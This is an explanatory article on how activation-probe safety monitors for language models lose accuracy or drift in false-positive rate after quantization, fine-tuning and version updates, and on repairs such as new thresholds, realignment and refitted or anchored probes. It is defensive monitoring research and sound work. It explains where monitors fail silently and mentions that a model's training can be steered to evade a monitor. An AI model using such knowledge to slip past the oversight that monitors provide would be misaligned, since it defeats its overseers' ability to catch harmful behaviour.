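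| Update | Combinations | Median change in AUROC | AUROC fell by 0.05 or more | AUROC ended below 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantization (five kinds) | 840 | −0.002 to −0.006 | 1.9% | 0% |
| LoRA | 720 | −0.037 | 43.3% | 13.8% |
| Merged LoRA | 720 | −0.038 | 43.2% | 13.8% |
| QLoRA | 240 | −0.057 | 53.8% | 13.8% |

Merging an adapter made almost no difference, so the damage comes from the change in weights and not from how the company runs the adapter. Duan has weaker evidence for concluding that fine-tuning a quantized model is especially risky, because the only QLoRA adapter was trained on safety data, while the LoRA figure averages over three kinds of training. In *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, Bakker and Louizos (2026) trained both kinds of adapter on the same refusal data and found no consistent difference. Duan's 2,520 combinations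 also provide less independent evidence than 2,520 separate tests would, since all the fine-tuning results come from four adapters for each model.

AUROC fell by at least 0.05 in 57% of combinations for personal information, 36% for harmful requests, 21% for high-stakes situations and 8% for refusal. These differences may be partly because some of the adapters directly changed how the model handles personal information. They also arise partly because a probe that starts with a lower AUROC can drop by 0.05 after a smaller rotation. The typical privacy probe started at 0.848 and the typical refusal probe at 0.993. In the two-dimensional example of harmful and benign prompts, with the scatter adjusted to match these figures, AUROC falls by 0.05 after a rotation of 36 degrees for the privacy probe and 50 degrees for the refusal probe.

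Refusal monitors may still need rechecking after an update. The XSTest labels describe the prompt, not whether the model refuses it, so this monitor is another detector of unsafe requests. It also did worse under different training. When Bakker and Louizos fine-tuned Qwen2.5 7B on 256 or 512 refusal examples, ordinary XSTest probes lost 0.048 to 0.081 of AUROC on average over the same six layers. How much a monitor degrades therefore depends on the update as well as on the concept.

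Fine-tuning worsened probe performance at most of the depths Duan tested, and the QLoRA adapter did the most harm in the middle layers. Quantization had little effect at any depth. The failures were concentrated in certain pairs of monitor and layer, many of which failed under both LoRA and QLoRA. In a smaller test of 12 combinations, probes that read the model's response lost 0.082, compared with 0.030 for probes that read the prompt.

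Refitted probes recovered a median of 98% of the lost AUROC in the 42 combinations where Duan tried them. Most of the information was therefore still available to a linear probe, but the recovery doesn't show that a rotation caused the loss.

### Why other frozen probes lost almost nothing

Tsatsos tested models updated with much heavier training. The distilled models, for example, were trained on 800,000 examples written with the help of a stronger model. Yet on XSTest, the AUROC of probes from the base models changed by only −0.011 to +0.027. If a probe's signal had shrunk in proportion to the rotation, the distilled models would have kept 82–86% of the separation between safe and unsafe prompts. They kept 88–98%, which suggests that part of the rotation was in directions that don't affect the probe's output.

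The choice of token may explain some of the disagreement. Duan read the last token of the chat format, just before the model's reply, while Tsatsos averaged over the last eight tokens of the plain prompt. *Represented but misread* (2026) compares these two kinds of position using probes for a text's authorship. Within the text, moving a probe between the base model and the final version reduced the separation between groups by at most 0.15 standard deviations on average. A loss of that size would lower an AUROC of 0.92 to about 0.90. At the last position, even probes trained and tested on the same version became less accurate after post-training in four of six model families.

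The choice of layer may matter too. Tsatsos picked the layer where a simple classifier worked best on the base model, whereas Duan used the same six layers throughout. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, also chose the best layer and averaged over tokens. AUROC hardly changed at that layer but fell by as much as 0.106 at others. Shire and Kim don't claim to know why their losses were smaller than Duan's, since the models, data and training also differed.

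The training stage at which a company fits its probe also matters. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports on probes fitted at successive training stages of 7B and 32B Olmo models. The probe direction in the base model was about 44 degrees from the later directions for the 7B model and about 34 degrees for the 32B model. After supervised fine-tuning, the first stage of post-training, the direction turned by less than 4 degrees over the remaining stages.

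Shire and Kim describe an anonymous study that applied frozen probes across the training stages of OLMo 3 7B and Qwen3 4B. That study also found that most of the gap between frozen and refitted probes appeared after supervised fine-tuning. A company that fits its monitor after this stage can probably expect less trouble from later stages.

### The same ranking with more false alarms

Suppose the scores of benign prompts follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A threshold of 2.326 then gives a false-positive rate of 1%. An update multiplies every score by 1.2 and adds 0.5. No two prompts change places, so the AUROC is exactly the same. But the benign scores now have a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 1.2, and the old threshold is only

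(2.326 − 0.5) / 1.2 = 1.52

standard deviations above the mean. About 6.4% of benign prompts now raise an alarm. The shift alone would have raised the rate to 3.4%, and the stretch alone to 2.6%.

If the harmful prompts' scores started with a mean of 3 and the same spread, the detection rate rises from 75% to 93%. A team that looked only at detection might think the update had improved its monitor. An update that multiplies the scores by 0.8 and subtracts 0.5 cuts the false alarm rate to 0.02%, but the monitor then catches only 30% of harmful prompts. The AUROC is again unchanged.

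Shire and Kim found both kinds of failure in real models. They trained linear probes to detect harmful prompts, set each probe's threshold to give a 1% false-positive rate, and applied the probes and thresholds unchanged after 16 public updates. They tested two of the updates on a second dataset, for a total of 18 comparisons. The false-positive rate at least doubled in ten comparisons and fell by more than half in one. AUROC never changed by more than 0.0058, and none of the 18 monitors met Duan's criteria for damage.

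| Update | False-positive rate, after ÷ before | Detection before | Detection after | AUROC before | AUROC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B v0.1, base to chat | 17.4 | 39.6% | 79.1% | 0.917 | 0.911 |
| Gemma 2 9B, base to chat | 6.8 | 41.3% | 68.1% | 0.920 | 0.921 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, base to chat | 1.6 | 37.1% | 42.7% | 0.909 | 0.913 |
| Llama 3 8B to Llama 3.1 8B, both base | 3.2 | 42.0% | 57.0% | 0.916 | 0.916 |
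| OLMo 2 7B, base to supervised fine-tuning | 5.9 | 71.0% | 89.8% | 0.973 | 0.976 |
| OLMo 2 7B, next stage of post-training | 1.1 | 82.9% | 83.7% | 0.986 | 0.986 |
| Mistral 7B chat, v0.1 to v0.2 | 0.06 | 73.8% | 36.5% | 0.978 | 0.973 |

In the first row, the average false-positive rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. (The ratio in the table is slightly higher than these two figures imply because it averages the ratios from 1,000 random splits of the benign prompts.) The last row shows the more dangerous failure, in which the monitor missed nearly two-thirds of harmful prompts.

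These results don't show which kinds of update are worst for a monitor. The monitor failed in eight of nine comparisons in the first group, mostly updates from a base model to a chat model, and in three of nine in the second, mostly updates that start from a chat model. But the first group used plain prompts, while the second mostly used chat formats. For OLMo 2, the format changed along with the weights, so either could have caused the jump. Some other updates also changed the model's settings.

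The average false-positive rate can also hide a larger increase on particular prompts. After the update from Phi-3 mini to Phi-3.5 mini, the rate on the main test set rose by only 17%, but the monitor flagged safe XSTest prompts more than twice as often. Tsatsos found a similar effect on benign requests that sound harmful. At the default threshold, the probes flagged 29–42% of these requests on the base models and 38–68% on the distilled ones.

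### Small changes matter more at low false-positive rates

In the bell-curve example, a threshold set for 5% false alarms produces 17% after the update, 3.4 times the target. A threshold set for 0.1% produces about 1.5%, or 15 times the target. The same change in the scores multiplies the false-alarm rate by more when the threshold is further out in the tail, where production monitors have to operate. In Shire and Kim's experiments, the false-alarm rate rose or fell by at least a factor of two in 11 of the 18 comparisons at a 1% target, but in only six at a 5% target.

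A brief fine-tune can raise a probe's false-positive rate far above its target. When Shire and Kim trained Mistral 7B on a safety dataset for 25 steps, the rate at the worst layer reached 21 times the target. The same amount of training on general instructions raised it to 1.6 times the target. Longer training didn't make the error larger. They suggest that safety training moves benign prompts towards the side the probe classifies as harmful, but they trained only one adapter for each combination of dataset and training length.

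Duan's reassuring results for quantization are about ranking, and Duan doesn't report how quantization affected false alarms at the old threshold. Quantization can also worsen ranking. Bakker and Louizos found that it lowered the average AUROC of ordinary probes by 0.02 to 0.04 on Qwen2.5 3B, mostly because of one layer, but barely affected the 7B model.

### Checking the threshold without new labels

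A company can check whether its false-positive rate has moved without labeling new data. It can run the benign prompts that it used to set the threshold through the new model and count how many now raise an alarm. Shire and Kim applied this check to 156 combinations of update, dataset and layer. It caught 94% of the cases in which the rate had at least doubled or halved, and correctly cleared 89% of the others.

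They also tried estimating the rate from the mean and standard deviation of the stored prompts' scores, as in the bell-curve example. This caught 92% of the damaged cases and cleared 90% of the others. A check based on Duan's AUROC criteria caught 2%. General measures of similarity were no more reliable. For the update from Llama 3 to Llama 3.1, CKA was at least 0.993 at every layer, yet the false-positive rate tripled.

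Counting the benign prompts above a threshold becomes unreliable when the target rate is very low. At a 1% target, about 10 of 1,000 benign prompts should exceed the threshold, but chance alone will often make it 7 or 13. Anthropic's production system flagged 0.05% of exchanges. At that rate, 1,000 prompts would produce an average of half a flag, and it would take about 20,000 to produce ten. The estimate from the mean and standard deviation needs fewer prompts, but it assumes that scores follow a bell curve, and real scores are most likely to depart from one in the far tail.

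### Setting a new threshold

The repair that takes the least work is to keep the probe and choose a new threshold using the same stored prompts. In the bell-curve example, a threshold of 1.2 × 2.326 + 0.5 = 3.29 restores both the 1% false-positive rate and the 75% detection rate. With 1,000 stored prompts, Shire and Kim brought the average false-positive rate to within 2% of its target in all nine comparisons of their first group.

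A new threshold can't restore a ranking that the update has damaged. After a 60-degree rotation in the two-dimensional example, a new threshold can bring false alarms back to 2.3%, but detection falls from 97.7% to 50%. Real updates caused much smaller losses. For the Mistral update in the first row of the table, detection fell from 39.6% before the update to 35.1% with the new threshold.

This repair takes one pass over the stored prompts, which have to resemble the benign prompts the monitor will receive in use and include no harmful ones. With 1,000 prompts and a 1% target, the threshold is near the tenth-highest score. When Shire and Kim added the ten harmful prompts that scored highest, those took all the top places, and the monitor missed more than 98% of harmful prompts at the new threshold.

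Unlabelled live traffic is a poor substitute for stored prompts, because its share of harmful prompts can change. Shire and Kim set the new threshold so that the monitor flagged the same share of traffic as before. When harmful prompts rose from 1% to 5% of traffic between the two measurements, detection on their main dataset fell to 20–23%.

### Mapping the new activations back to the old ones

Realignment instead translates the new model's activations into the old model's coordinates before the frozen probe reads them. The operator runs the same unlabelled prompts through both versions. Each prompt i gives an old vector hᵢ and a new vector h′ᵢ, and the operator looks for a matrix A that turns the new vectors into the old ones. Ridge regression minimises

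Σ‖hᵢ − Ah′ᵢ‖² + λ‖A‖²,

where λ penalises large entries in A. The Procrustes method minimises only the first term, but requires A to be a rotation or a mirror image. Ridge regression can also undo stretching and shearing, but with vectors of 4,096 entries it has to learn nearly 17 million numbers. With either method, subtracting each version's average first takes care of a translation.

The realigned score is w·(Ah′) + b, which equals (Aᵀw)·h′ + b. The operator can therefore calculate the new probe weights, Aᵀw, once and run the monitor with the same amount of compute as before. The same map works for every probe that reads that layer. The main practical requirement is access to the old model's activations, so the operator has to store them or keep the old model available.

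Realignment works very well when measured by AUROC. Duan tested it on 216 combinations, of which 111 needed repair, and all 111 were repaired. The criterion was lenient, since a probe only had to recover half its lost AUROC or end above 0.70, but recovery was close to complete. Privacy probes, which started at 0.855, ended between 0.853 and 0.861, and harmfulness probes ended slightly above their starting point. Random rotations and maps fitted to mismatched prompts made the probes much worse, so the improvement didn't come from applying just any map.

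The old threshold often remains wrong after realignment. Shire and Kim tested it in 27 cases (their 18 comparisons plus nine fine-tunes of their own) and counted it as wrong if the false-positive rate missed its target by more than a factor of 1.5. It was wrong in all 27 cases with the ridge map and in 13 with the Procrustes map. The ranking stayed intact in every case, but in these experiments the frozen probes had also kept their ranking without realignment.

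One possible reason is that regression tends to predict values closer to the average than the true values. If realigned benign scores have a standard deviation of 0.8 instead of 1, a threshold of 2.326 flags 0.18% of them instead of 1%, even though their ranking is unchanged. Shire and Kim's early tests of this explanation gave mixed results. Whatever the cause, an operator who realigns a probe should measure its false-positive rate and, if necessary, choose a new threshold.

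Realignment may also fall short after larger changes to the model. In the anonymous study of OLMo 3 and Qwen3 that Shire and Kim describe, it closed much of the gap between the frozen probe and a refitted one, but the realigned probe sometimes did worse than the refitted one, or even worse than the frozen one.

### Fitting a new probe

Refitting a monitor requires labelled examples, but not always new ones. If the labels describe the prompts, the operator can run the original training set through the new model and retrain the monitor on the resulting activations. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* did this with its labelled prompts and responses after every training step. If the labels describe what the model itself did, such as whether it lied or refused, the old labels no longer apply and someone has to label the new model's behaviour.

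A refitted probe can also benefit from an update that makes the concept clearer. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026) fitted truth probes to the base and post-trained versions of OLMo 3. With any given number of labels, the probes made fewer errors on the post-trained versions. A realigned probe may not benefit from this improvement, because realignment is meant to reproduce the old activations. A refitted probe's scores are on a new scale, so it always needs a new threshold.

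### What the repairs do to a reassigned direction

Reassignment is harder to repair than a shift or a rotation because the old direction still gives strong readings. In the earlier example, the frozen probe's direction came to encode whether a prompt is in French, while harm moved to another direction. A new threshold would keep the false-positive rate at its 1% target, but the benign prompts flagged would be those that score highest for French, and the monitor would catch harmful prompts only by chance.

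Realignment can solve this problem if the paired prompts include harmful ones. Fitting the map to those pairs links the old reading for harm to the new direction for harm. If all the paired prompts are benign, harm barely varies among them, so they provide little evidence of that link.

| What the update did | New threshold | Realignment | Refitted probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | repairs the monitor | repairs the monitor | repairs the monitor |
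| Rotation by 60° | restores the false-positive rate, but detection stays low | repairs the monitor | repairs the monitor |
| Erasure | restores only the false-positive rate | fails | fails |
| Reassignment, with harm moved to a new direction | restores only the false-positive rate | works if the paired prompts vary in harm | repairs the monitor |

The table describes ideal cases. In practice, fine-tuning is more likely to reassign a direction only partially, since Galichin and colleagues found that old features start to fire on new inputs. For example, a violence direction might also start to fire on refused requests for pirated software. Realignment can then remove the extra activity only if the paired prompts include such requests and a linear map can separate them from violence.

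These repairs don't correct a probe that was mislabelled from the start. If the original probe detected alarming words instead of harmful intent, successful realignment makes it detect alarming words again, and refitting on the same examples may too. Realignment can also hide a real change in the model. If fine-tuning has led a model to treat fiction as real, a map trained to recreate the old activations may make a truth monitor report the old model's judgement when it should report the new one.

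### Probes that compare each prompt with reference prompts

A company could also choose a monitor that is less sensitive to updates in the first place. Bakker and Louizos describe each prompt by its angles to a fixed set of reference prompts, called anchors, usually a few hundred of them. If a is an anchor's activation vector, the probe's input for that anchor is

angle = arccos(h·a / (‖h‖‖a‖)).

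Rotating the model's vector h and the anchor a together doesn't change the angle between them. The probe's input has one entry per anchor, however long the model's vectors are, so the same probe can run on an entirely different model. The main version joins the vectors from many layers end to end before measuring the angles.

After refusal training, these probes lost 0.001 to 0.042 AUROC on Qwen2.5 models, compared with 0.048 to 0.098 for ordinary probes. Resistance to rotation doesn't seem to be the main reason for the smaller loss. The best results came from comparing new activations with the anchors' activations from before the update, and a rotation changes the angles between them. Recalculating the anchors with the updated model should have cancelled any shared rotation, but for the multi-layer probes it usually made no difference or made the results worse.

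Using several layers may matter more than anchoring. Anchored probes that read a single layer did worse than ordinary probes on the 7B model, with losses of 0.065 to 0.130. These ordinary probes also read one layer each, so an ordinary probe trained on all six layers would be a useful control.

When Bakker and Louizos moved anchored probes between separately trained models, the probes kept, on average, at least 85% of their above-chance AUROC in each group of tasks. Some transfers failed completely, however. Transferred probes that predicted whether a model would solve a mathematics problem had an AUROC of only 0.52 on GPT-OSS 20B, compared with about 0.79 for probes trained on that model. Performance at low false-positive rates also fell more than AUROC did. Anchors may therefore make a monitor easier to carry over, but the company still has to test it on the new model.

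### What to recheck

A monitor moved to another layer needs a new probe and a new threshold, because concept directions can rotate substantially within a few layers. A model update is also a reason to reconsider which layer to monitor, even if the monitor's settings haven't changed. In Shire and Kim's first group, the false-positive rate at the worst layer rose 3- to 54-fold, depending on the update. Refitting probes at several layers of the updated model shows whether the original layer is still a good choice.

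When users start sending longer texts, the operator should measure how often the monitor raises false alarms on benign texts of the new length, and how often it detects a short attack placed at different points in a long text. Conversations need their own tests, because a role the model is playing can change what a truth probe seems to track. The operator has to repeat these checks after an update. Suppose an update doubles each token's chance of causing a false alarm from one in a million to two in a million. The false-positive rate rises from 0.1% to 0.2% for a prompt of 1,000 tokens, but from 59% to 83% for one of 900,000 tokens. The main experiments on updates used short prompts, so it is largely unknown how updates affect monitoring of long texts.

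After any change of model version, including quantization, the operator should first run the stored benign prompts and count the false alarms at the threshold in use. A separate set of benign prompts that sound dangerous will show whether false alarms have become concentrated among such prompts. The operator should also check whether the chat format or default system prompt has changed, because either change can shift the monitor's scores.

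The operator then measures how many stored harmful prompts the monitor detects, at the old threshold and at the new one if it has been reset. If detection has fallen, refitting the probe shows whether the information is still available at that layer. Results for each category of harm matter as well as the average. Operators should keep some of these prompts secret, because someone who controls a model's training can make it evade a monitor.

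A company with many monitors may not be able to test them all at once. Duan trained a model to predict which probes an update would damage, using only information available before testing the new version. Rechecking the 30% of combinations that this predictor ranked most at risk found up to 38 percentage points more of the large drops in AUROC than using the best simple rule. However, the predictor was barely better than the simple rules on a model that wasn't in its training data. It also predicts only losses in AUROC, so a monitor it ranks as safe may still have the wrong threshold.
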